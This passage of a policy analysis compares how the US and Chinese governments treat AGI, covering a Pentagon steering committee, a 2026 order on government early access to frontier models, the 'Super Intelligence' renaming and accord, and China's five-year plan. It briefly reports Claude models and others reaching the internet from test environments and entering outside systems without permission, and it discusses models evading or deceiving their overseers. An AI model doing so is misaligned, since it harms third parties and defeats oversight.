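Four months after the plan, Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission. The order called this national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its purpose is much narrower than the commission's. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, must combine their supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The order gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

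The order does not mention AGI. It develops ideas already in the Action Plan, which recommended automated laboratories, better scientific datasets and secure computing at the Department of Energy. Although AGI is not the mission's goal, the mission could affect the pace of AI, because semiconductors are among its priority fields and better chips make AI training cheaper. A future government that wanted a state AGI project would also already have part of the equipment.

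### The Pentagon's committee

Congress has been more willing to use the term AGI. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bill that led to the Pentagon's steering committee eight days after the Action Plan came out. A revised version became law in December 2025 as section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. The U.S. Congress requires the committee to develop options for defending against an adversary's use of AGI, and to write a strategy that covers how people can override AI systems. It must meet at least once every three months, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of its report.

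Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, found that as of 30 June 2026 no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of public evidence does not prove neglect. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues fear that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult disagreements.

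Some members of Congress have tried to prevent this. In March 2026 Banks wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days on the committee. According to Axios, Banks told Hegseth that many experts expect AI to soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research. In June, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon in an amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33, the text of the next defence bill.

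The department's own priorities may be a bigger obstacle. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Another section of the same defence act orders a standard assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems, but the first assessments are not due until January 2028. They will exclude any system with fewer than 500 users a year, and any that the Pentagon uses only for research. These exclusions could easily cover an early AGI, because the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people, as Basumallik and colleagues point out.

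### The three tests

The Action Plan fails the first test because it never names AGI. It fails the second more narrowly. The White House writes that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and if somebody builds AGI, the most powerful system will be an AGI. But the goal is relative, so the United States would meet it by staying ahead of China even if AI progress stopped.

The third test is the hardest to apply. If an American company announced that its new model could do most intellectual work and was designing its own successor, the Action Plan would have CAISI seek the company's cooperation and test the model for hacking and weapons risks. If the company were foreign, the intelligence agencies would report on it. The plan doesn't assign anyone to find out whether people could still control the model, or require anyone to act on what is discovered about its abilities.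 It therefore fails this test too, although some of its measures would help a government that had to improvise.

| Document | Names AGI | Aims at AGI | Plans for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 (revoked) | No | No | Partly: developers report on models that could evade control |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | No | No | Partly: voluntary tests for autonomous malice and automated AI development |
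| US-China commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | No | No |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | No | No | No |
| Defence act, section 1535, December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, but only analysis and policy drafting |

Biden's two documents do better than the Action Plan on the third test because they direct attention to the abilities that make AGI dangerous, though neither settles what the government should do about them. Section 1535 does best, but it expires on 31 December 2027. In June 2026, Amodei forecast that powerful AI was one or two years away, so the committee could disband just before or just after the arrival of the technology it exists to study.

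## What changed when the US government adopted the term "Super Intelligence"?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change which systems American law covers or start a project to build superintelligence. Other measures that year did more. In June Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government early access to some frontier models, and on the day of the renaming six companies promised to have outsiders audit their safety controls. These steps go further than the AI Action Plan, but they do not give the government power to stop a model.

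### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had already invited top AI executives in late May when it abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft. The two versions differ in how long officials may examine a model before others get it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft allowed up to 90 days and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

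Most of the order concerns defence against hackers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and repair software flaws together. The section on frontier models, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to design this procedure:

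1. Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the president's science adviser and the government's cybersecurity chiefs first.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
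4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Developers can decline to take part at any point. Trump's order also bars officials from using this section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

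The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, while the one in Biden's 2023 order depended on the computing used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below a fixed computing threshold. A test of the model's abilities would still catch it. However, the NSA's threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly.

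The procedure could also miss an early AGI. The 30 days come before a company shares a model with partners, so a company that kept its best model in-house to do AI research would not trigger them. The tests also cover only cyber skills. A model that could design its own successor would probably cross the threshold, because it would have to be an excellent programmer. Officials would then know how well it hacks but might learn little about whether people could control it.

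### A new name for the same technology

Trump had wanted to rename AI for more than a year. On the day the Action Plan came out in July 2025, he told an AI summit that he couldn't stand the word "artificial", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. He proposed "super intelligence" to the UN General Assembly in September 2026 and then asked followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between that and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order cites no other consultation.

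Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires agencies to use the new term in official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to rewrite old contracts, grants or regulations, and the president cannot rewrite statutes. The order gives the term the existing legal definition of AI, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley.

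That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, is broad. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, uses automated analysis to turn it into a model, and uses the model to work out what to do.

An ordinary spam filter fits:

- **Objective.** People want junk mail kept out of the inbox.
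- **Perception.** The filter reads the sender, subject and words of each message.
- **Model.** It has learned from thousands of messages that users marked as junk which features tend to go together with spam.
- **Decision.** It estimates that a new message is, say, 97% likely to be spam and moves it to the junk folder, which changes a virtual environment.

The filter was therefore AI under federal law before September, and an agency that announces a new one today should call it Super Intelligence, the same official name that a true superintelligence would have. A simpler filter that only blocks a fixed list of addresses might not qualify as AI, since it has not learned a model.

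Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. People have already begun to confuse the new meaning with the existing one. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains the order to privacy professionals and stresses that the immediate change is linguistic, but the new term appears as one word, "superintelligence", in the summary above the article.

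The government's own website shows how misleading the name can be. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens by saying that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. Readers who knew only the older meaning would think the United States had made superintelligence a national goal. The initiatives listed below that line are the Genesis Mission for science, faster permits for data centres, technology exports to allies, and AI lessons and a competition for schools. With "AI" in place of the new term, the opening line repeats the Action Plan's aim of staying ahead. The site also describes the Genesis Mission as using super intelligence, although Trump launched it ten months before the renaming.

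"Super Intelligence" could still come to mean something different from "AI" in law. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the term and any changes to the statutes that refer to AI. The deadline was 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it. A proposal that kept the present definition would only complete the renaming. A definition limited to systems above some level of ability would be much more useful for planning, because Congress could attach duties to it, but agencies would then need another term for simpler systems such as spam filters. In either case, the old definition stands until Congress changes it. The Pentagon's steering committee must also still study "artificial general intelligence", because a statute requires it.

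### The Accord and the task force

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has its own superintelligence project, did not sign.

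*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its frontier models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It is also to make sure the models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds. An independent outside auditor is to make its own assessment. A committee of independent board members is to receive reports from all of them and see that problems get fixed.

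The arrangement resembles how large companies control their accounts, with internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee. It suits AI less well so far because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules and the backing of the law, while the six companies have only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The companies also accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

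The promise about hacking addresses a problem that had already occurred. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. These were mild cases of loss of control, a danger that the Accord addresses and the Action Plan left out. Because the Accord covers training, it also applies to models that a company never releases.

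All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

A few days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to follow it up. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton, its chair, is the Director of National Intelligence and oversees the country's spy agencies. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for answering questions about how the government should handle AI's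 rapid development. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The council could study loss of control under the third subject. But a recommendation for strict rules would be surprising, because Sacks, who co-chairs the council, dismissed Amodei's proposals for binding controls as regulatory capture.

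The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement saying the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The statement lists Musk's SpaceX where the September reports listed his xAI.

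These dates make it possible to check whether a company has done what it promised, which is useful in a voluntary scheme. But an auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to check against until the end of January. Stan (2026) also observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline without learning anything about its models by the spring.

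### What Trump and Kratsios have said about the danger

Trump's statements about AI risk changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed a safety agreement with the people who had voiced some of those fears, but vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

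Trump's policy changed less than his language. By November he accepted that there was something to manage, but he still opposed strong regulation and judged any safeguard by how it would affect the race with China. Officials who wanted a binding plan for AGI would have to persuade him that it would do little to reduce the US lead. The audits and early access he has approved meet that standard because they don't force any company to delay a model.

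Kratsios made a similar argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September, saying that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could hold back innovation, according to Wiley. He pointed instead to American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses, and promoted American technology. This position leaves little room for the coordination between states that Amodei and Jakub Pachocki had asked for that month. The United States could still make a narrow agreement with another government, such as one on reporting incidents, without creating an institution. But if a foreign company lost control of a powerful system, American officials would probably have to arrange a joint response during the emergency.

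### Is this the beginning of a plan?

Executive Order 14434 changed only the name. Wiley concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. The president chose the term by online poll and applied it to school competitions, which does not amount to adopting the companies' forecasts. The renaming may do some harm, because officials who need to warn about superintelligence in the older sense must now explain that they do not mean software in general.

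On the other reading, the measures together form the beginning of a plan for very capable systems. Lawyers suggested something like this in June, before the Accord existed. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the June order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Law firms sell advice on new rules and so have some reason to stress their importance, but later events have supported them. Four months after the June order, the companies had agreed to monitor alignment, and a task force that included the vice president had commissioned work on the control of models.

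The White House describes its own record differently. Its June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), lists a legislative framework on subjects such as child protection and free speech, agreements to put eight companies' AI on the military's classified networks, and the June order, which it presents as a way to advance innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. This is a programme for using AI widely and defending against hackers. The autumn safety measures also followed incidents with existing models, so they do not show that anyone in the government was preparing for AGI.

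What the measures would do if AGI came matters more. In the earlier example of an American company whose new model is designing its own successor, the NSA would now have a threshold to apply, in addition to the Action Plan's voluntary tests. The company's auditor and board committee would have agreed duties to look for signs that the model was escaping control, and Clayton's task force would expect to hear of any incident. This is an improvement because more people would be looking, some of them at the right danger. But the company could refuse to give the government access, and if the auditor found that the model was deceiving its makers, no official would have a new power to make the company shut it down. The second reading is therefore partly right, but most of the plan is still missing.

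Neither the June order nor the renaming refers to AGI in the sense used in the first test. The June order mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and "Super Intelligence" in Executive Order 14434 and the Accord means all kinds of AI.

The measures also fail the second test. The June order refers to "global AI dominance", a relative goal like the Action Plan's. The race on the government's website has the same goal with a different name.

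Executive Order 14434 fails the third test because its only task is to draft a definition. The June order partly passes because it requires a named official to set a threshold, but the threshold concerns hacking and the response depends on the company's consent. The Accord gives companies, but not public bodies, tasks that would matter if AGI came. The task force comes closest to planning. It has a chair, a deadline and a commissioned study of model control, but so far it has no instructions for what to do when control fails. Its 120 days end less than two weeks after the Pentagon's report on AGI is due.

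## Have Beijing city and China's central government made AGI a goal?

Beijing's city government has treated AGI as a research goal since 2023. China's central government has been more guarded. In its five-year plan of March 2026, it promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the promise takes up half a sentence in a 62-chapter document. Analysts disagree about how much the promise means, partly because the official Chinese term, like "Super Intelligence" in the United States, can cover quite ordinary software. When journalists write "Beijing" to mean the central government, readers can also easily mistake the city's policy for the country's.

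### One term, two translations

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", because its first two characters mean "general" or "for general use". The second translation fits any chatbot that can both write a poem and summarise a contract. Heide leaves the choice to context in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a 2023 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Heide also cites a definition from the state-run Economic Daily: "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This seems to describe something more ambitious than a chatbot, but it does not require human-level ability.

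Chinese writers close to the government often use the term 通用人工智能 for technology that already exists. China Electronics News (2024) said that AI had already entered a stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models". CCID (2025), a think tank under the industry ministry, measured the 通用人工智能 industry by the size of the market for large language models. If those models qualify, a promise to develop 通用人工智能 is a promise to improve technology that China has had for years.

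The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan on 20 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Johnson (2025) argues in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that the plan made AGI a long-term research aim. The main evidence is the plan's reference to "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The phrase contains 通用人工智能, but translating it with "general-purpose" makes as much sense here as "general". The phrase also describes theoretical research, which a government can fund without intending to build the technology.

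The article's other quotation from 2017 is weaker. It refers to AI with "strong generalization capabilities", which in machine learning means that a system performs well on data it was not trained on. A program that finds tumours in scans from an unfamiliar hospital generalises well, though it can do nothing else. The article also contradicts itself, because it later states that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能. Heide found that the 2017 plan and its successors rarely mention general systems. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *china declares agi development to be a part of 5 year plan* also prefers "general-purpose" as the translation. The 2017 plan is therefore poor evidence that China set out to build AGI then.

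### Beijing's measures of May 2023

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023) contain 21 points in five groups:

- **Computing power (3 points).** The city would pool capacity from commercial cloud companies, build public computing centres and manage several clouds through one platform.
- **Data (3 points).** It would assemble training datasets, including high-quality Chinese text, and set up a platform where professionals label data.
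- **Models (5 points).** It would support research on algorithms, tools for cleaning data, tests of large models, software for AI chips and new paths to general AI.
- **Uses (6 points).** These are government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, self-driving cars and city management.
- **Regulation (4 points).** The city would try out more flexible supervision in its Zhongguancun technology zone, help developers through security assessments and algorithm registration, and tighten data protection and research ethics.

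Computing power comes first because the city was short of it. Heide, who also read a companion plan for industry partnerships, reports that officials called the need "urgent", and links the shortage to American export controls on chips. The city wanted Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to provide subsidised capacity, and planned to use more in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Nine organisations joined a similar partnership for data.

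The safety provisions are partly about political control. They would require models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those that could sway public opinion on a large scale, to pass a security assessment. Heide also found support for research on aligning models with human intentions, an unusual subject for a city government in 2023. That research would matter a great deal if somebody built AGI.

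The city's official English version uses "AGI" throughout, even where the word makes little sense. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, "AGI technologies" would handle risk control, investment advice and customer support in finance, and would answer questions and speed up applications in government offices. Customer support does not require a machine as capable as a person, so most of the document must concern large language models and similar systems.

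In Point 11, by contrast, the city promises to develop basic theory for 通用人工智能 and to investigate three routes: general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a robot or another body) and brain-inspired intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation quotes the Chinese wording, 探索通用人工智能新路径, and translates it as "exploring new paths toward AGI". Chatbots were already on the market by May 2023, so a search for new paths implies a goal that had not yet been reached. "AGI" is therefore the better translation here, and the city was asking researchers to work towards it.

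### The institute and the other local programmes

Beijing had supported such research before it published the measures. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision expert, returned from the United States and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in September 2020, according to BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general AI", 2026). The Jamestown Foundation says the city government and two national ministries backed the institute. BIGAI's task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is much closer to AGI than to a general-purpose chatbot.

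BIGAI is no longer only a municipal project. In 2021 Zhu set up special classes in general AI at Peking University and Tsinghua University. In 2023 the institute and Peking University founded a national key laboratory for general AI that works across different media, with Zhu as its director. A training programme for young researchers began the same year with support from the Ministry of Education. In 2024 the institute presented "Tong Tong", a simulated little girl that it called the world's first general intelligent agent, and the city mentioned the agent in its annual work report. Tong Tong does not meet any usual definition of AGI, but the laboratory shows that the Chinese state supports people who say they aim to build AGI.

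Other places have used the term more loosely. The Jamestown Foundation describes Anhui province's three-year plan for general AI (2023 to 2025). A linked national competition in the Anhui city of Wuhu drew more than 300 teams in December 2023. Winners could get financing and publicity, and in some cases subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects to the province. A similar competition in Inner Mongolia attracted more than 120 companies that month. Both contests rewarded applications, so by "general AI" their organisers probably meant large models. Provinces that want to attract AI companies also have a reason to use a fashionable term.

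Shanghai's programme looks more like research on AGI. In April 2025 the city's economic commission invited work on "new generation" 通用人工智能 and divided it into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Two of these also appear in Beijing's point 11. The list suggests that officials in both cities saw several routes to general intelligence and did not expect larger language models alone to achieve it.

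### The central government's documents

The Politburo, the group of 24 senior officials who lead the Communist Party, endorsed 通用人工智能 a few weeks before Beijing published its measures. In Heide's translation, the summary of its April 2023 meeting said that officials should attach importance to developing general AI, build "an innovation ecosystem" and attach importance to preventing risks. No earlier Politburo summary had promoted general AI. Heide interpreted the sentence as a shift towards the kind of systems that OpenAI and DeepMind were building. That fits either translation of the term, because both companies were making chatbots and aiming at AGI. The summary did not set a target or assign a task to any body.

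In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to put AI into every part of the economy and public life. Under the opinions, more than 70% of the country should have adopted new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". China could meet the first two targets without any advance in what AI can do, and the third is too vague to require one. The opinions do not mention 通用人工智能.

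The Chinese government's outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*) does use the term AGI. In chapter 12, on computing, algorithms and data, the government encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and promises to 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

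English translations of the clause differ. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, writes "Artificial General Intelligence". EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the whole plan, uses "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", although the Chinese has no word for "actively". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) for the translation "general-purpose AI".

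The sentence after the clause supports translating 通用人工智能 as "AGI", because in it the government promises to develop 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", alongside models for particular industries. The drafters therefore had a separate term for the general-purpose systems that already exist, which they used for something to develop and apply now, and they used 通用人工智能 for something whose path is still unknown. Costigan also infers from the word "pathways" that the government has a longer-term aim in mind, so the disagreement over translation matters less here than it does for the 2017 plan.

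### How the plan's wording compares with Beijing's

The central government's clause on general AI is almost a copy of one in Beijing city's policy from nearly three years earlier. The city wrote "explore new paths" to general AI in 2023, and the central government wrote "explore development paths" in 2026. Foreign commentators treated the national phrase as new.

The surrounding text differs much more. Beijing put the term in its title and, after promising to explore the subject, committed to basic theory and three lines of research. The central government gave the subject one clause, with no budget, deadline or responsible institution. The plan's chapter on main objectives includes growth of at least 7% a year in research spending but does not mention AI.

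The government's verbs also show how much it cares about each goal. It promises "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" for integrated circuits and several other technologies. It wants to seize the commanding heights of AI *applications* in industry. It will "explore" general AI, a verb it also uses for introducing spring and autumn school holidays and lengthening compulsory education. Chinese officials use "explore" for ideas they may try and later drop.

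Still, the plan's drafters chose to add the clause. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in the Beijing organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, found that many formulations in the plan repeat the AI Plus opinions nearly word for word, but that the promise to explore general AI is an exception. Five-year plans also influence budgets and officials' incentives for years, and the government requires every region and department to turn this one into specific tasks. The clause had no budget in March 2026 but could get one in a later, more detailed plan.

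### Conflicting counts and conflicting "firsts"

Concordia AI counted 30 references to AI in the plan. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's forum, counted 52, compared with six in the previous plan of 2021.

Both counts are probably right for the text they cover. The main text contains 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", 30 times. The complete plan also has boxes listing projects, which some published copies omit. AI appears 21 times in EUCLERA's English translation of the box on AI Plus, which brings the total to 51. A difference of one could easily come from another box or from the translation. Neither count is much evidence about AGI, since 通用人工智能, "artificial general intelligence", appears only once in the main text.

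The claims about whether the clause was the first mention of AGI are harder to reconcile. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Concordia AI calls it the first since the Politburo's mention in 2023. The State Council used the same characters in 2017, so Trivium's claim holds only if they meant something else then. They probably did, for the reasons above, but that is a judgement about translation. It is safer to say that no earlier five-year plan had named general AI.

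### Is AGI central to China's strategy?

A Jamestown Foundation article gives the fullest argument that AGI is a goal of Chinese policy. According to the article, the policy has two inseparable parts: breakthroughs at the frontier, which would give the state its own general intelligence, and diffusion of AI, which brings growth and political support. Xi Jinping asked scientists in 2018 to venture into AI's uncharted territory, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the initiative and win the advantage. Local governments tried out AGI programmes between those dates. In 2025, the industry ministry and the State Council tied advanced models to the modernisation of the economy.

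The article's local evidence is solid, especially on BIGAI, but its evidence about the central government depends on treating every advanced model as a step towards AGI. The article acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and describes the 2025 speech as a "tacit endorsement". The industry ministry's meeting in June 2025 concerned the use in factories of "general large models", which already exist. The article also finds "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI" in the AI Plus opinions, but these terms are so loose that they could cover an ordinary government chatbot, and by that standard the US Action Plan would also be an AGI strategy.

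In October 2025, the article described AGI as an explicit policy goal, though the main national documents hardly supported this at the time. Five months later, the central government put a clause on general AI into the five-year plan. The clause is much weaker than "central to strategy" implies, but it moves national policy in the direction the article described.

Trivium China and Concordia AI base their more cautious reading on the clause itself. Trivium suggests two reasons for the word "exploring": the government may doubt that making current models ever larger is the only way to more general AI, or it may not want to build national strategy on a contested concept. The text supports the first reason, because the clause follows a list of four different kinds of technology. The government could have this doubt and still want more general AI. AI Safety in China says the wording gives no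 near date and shows no confidence in any one approach, and concludes that the government still cares most about nearer-term applications. The text devotes an entire chapter to applications, which supports this conclusion.

The government's annual work report, which sets out what ministries should do in the coming year, is even better evidence of its priorities. Costigan points out that the 2026 report does not mention AGI, although the five-year plan released at the same time, which runs to 2030, includes general AI.

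Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* looks mainly at companies and finds them competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. The founder of DeepSeek and the head of Alibaba are exceptions who talk openly about AGI. Brookings contrasts this with the $650 billion that four American companies have announced in AI spending for 2026. This is ambiguous evidence of what the Chinese government wants, because Brookings attributes China's approach partly to American chip controls and a lack of money, and China may want to race for AGI even if it can't afford to. The five-year plan is also consistent with this possibility. In it, the government promises breakthroughs in chips and says it will study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would help with training AGI but would also serve millions of ordinary users.

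In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, made the stronger claim that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They wrote that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and that there was no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. They also said that most influential policy advisers thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate for AGI. The five-year plan came later, but it hardly weakens their argument, because it promises to explore AGI without making it a priority or target.

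In September 2026 another article in The Wire China called it a "misconception" that Chinese companies were not focused on the frontier, citing two new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two Claude models. The Wire China article blamed the misconception on analysts who had inferred from the government's interest in deployment that China was "not AGI-pilled", slang for not being convinced that AGI is coming and matters enormously. Dean Ball, who helped to draft America's AI Action Plan, had said something similar in December 2025, in a remark that Qian quotes.

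The objection to the inference is sound, because a government that wants AI in every factory may also want AGI, and the same chips, data and engineers serve both purposes. But the quality of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows only that a Chinese company might reach AGI, not that the State Council has asked for it. Foreign governments should still take that possibility seriously.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the central government wants China to have AGI eventually with whether it is organising the country to get there first. The evidence suggests that it wants AGI, since it supports a laboratory with that purpose and has told officials to explore ways to achieve it. Nothing in the published documents suggests a national effort to be first. They would not reveal a secret programme, but their targets and most forceful language concern other goals.

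### Central statements since the summer of 2026

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first in-person appearance there. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls it his biggest speech on AI yet. DigiChina's *Forum* on the event connects it with a new initiative from the internet regulator and the state planning agency, and the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Chatham House sees the conference as an effort to win over developing countries and help set the rules for AI.

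The five-year plan had already listed the new organisation in its box on AI Plus, so the central government carried out that promise within four months. The plan's promise on general AI has had no equally visible follow-up.

Local officials seem to have understood the plan as a call to spread AI. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued on 31 July, has two main targets for 2030. The first is a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan, and the second, which repeats the national AI Plus target, is adoption of new AI devices and agents above 90%. A week later, China Electronics News (2026) wrote that the core of AI Plus was to let applications lead, citing the December 2025 economic conference, the 2026 work report and the five-year plan. If ministries had privately told cities to compete over AGI, signs of it would likely have appeared in Chongqing,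 since the city says it wants to become a national centre for AI innovation.

### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

The five-year plan contains more about safety than about general AI. In chapter 14, the government promises to manage AI risks throughout a system's life, with arrangements for "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" (EUCLERA's translation), and to strengthen algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments. Concordia AI traces the language on monitoring and emergencies to Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, which suggests that top leaders support it.

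These are the right functions for a government worried about AGI. Monitoring could reveal that a model had begun to evade its operators, a warning could reach ministers before the damage spread, and an emergency team could shut down the computers involved. Chapter 12 also promises a system for evaluating what models can do, which officials would need in order to notice AGI. But the only abuses named in the chapter on regulation are misuse of data, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. It does not mention loss of control or automated AI research, or say who would do the monitoring or give the warning. China's separate AI safety framework and national emergency plan fill some of these gaps.

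Some officials and delegates at the March meetings where the plan appeared were more specific. AI Safety in China reports that the industry minister, Li Lecheng (whom it calls Li Yuecheng), said AI must "remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, who runs a cybersecurity company and sits on the state's main advisory body, warned that AI with superhuman abilities could escape human control. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency mechanism across several departments, with regular drills. The drills would be especially useful because they would force departments to settle in advance who can order a shutdown. Only Li spoke for the government, and he announced no new duties.

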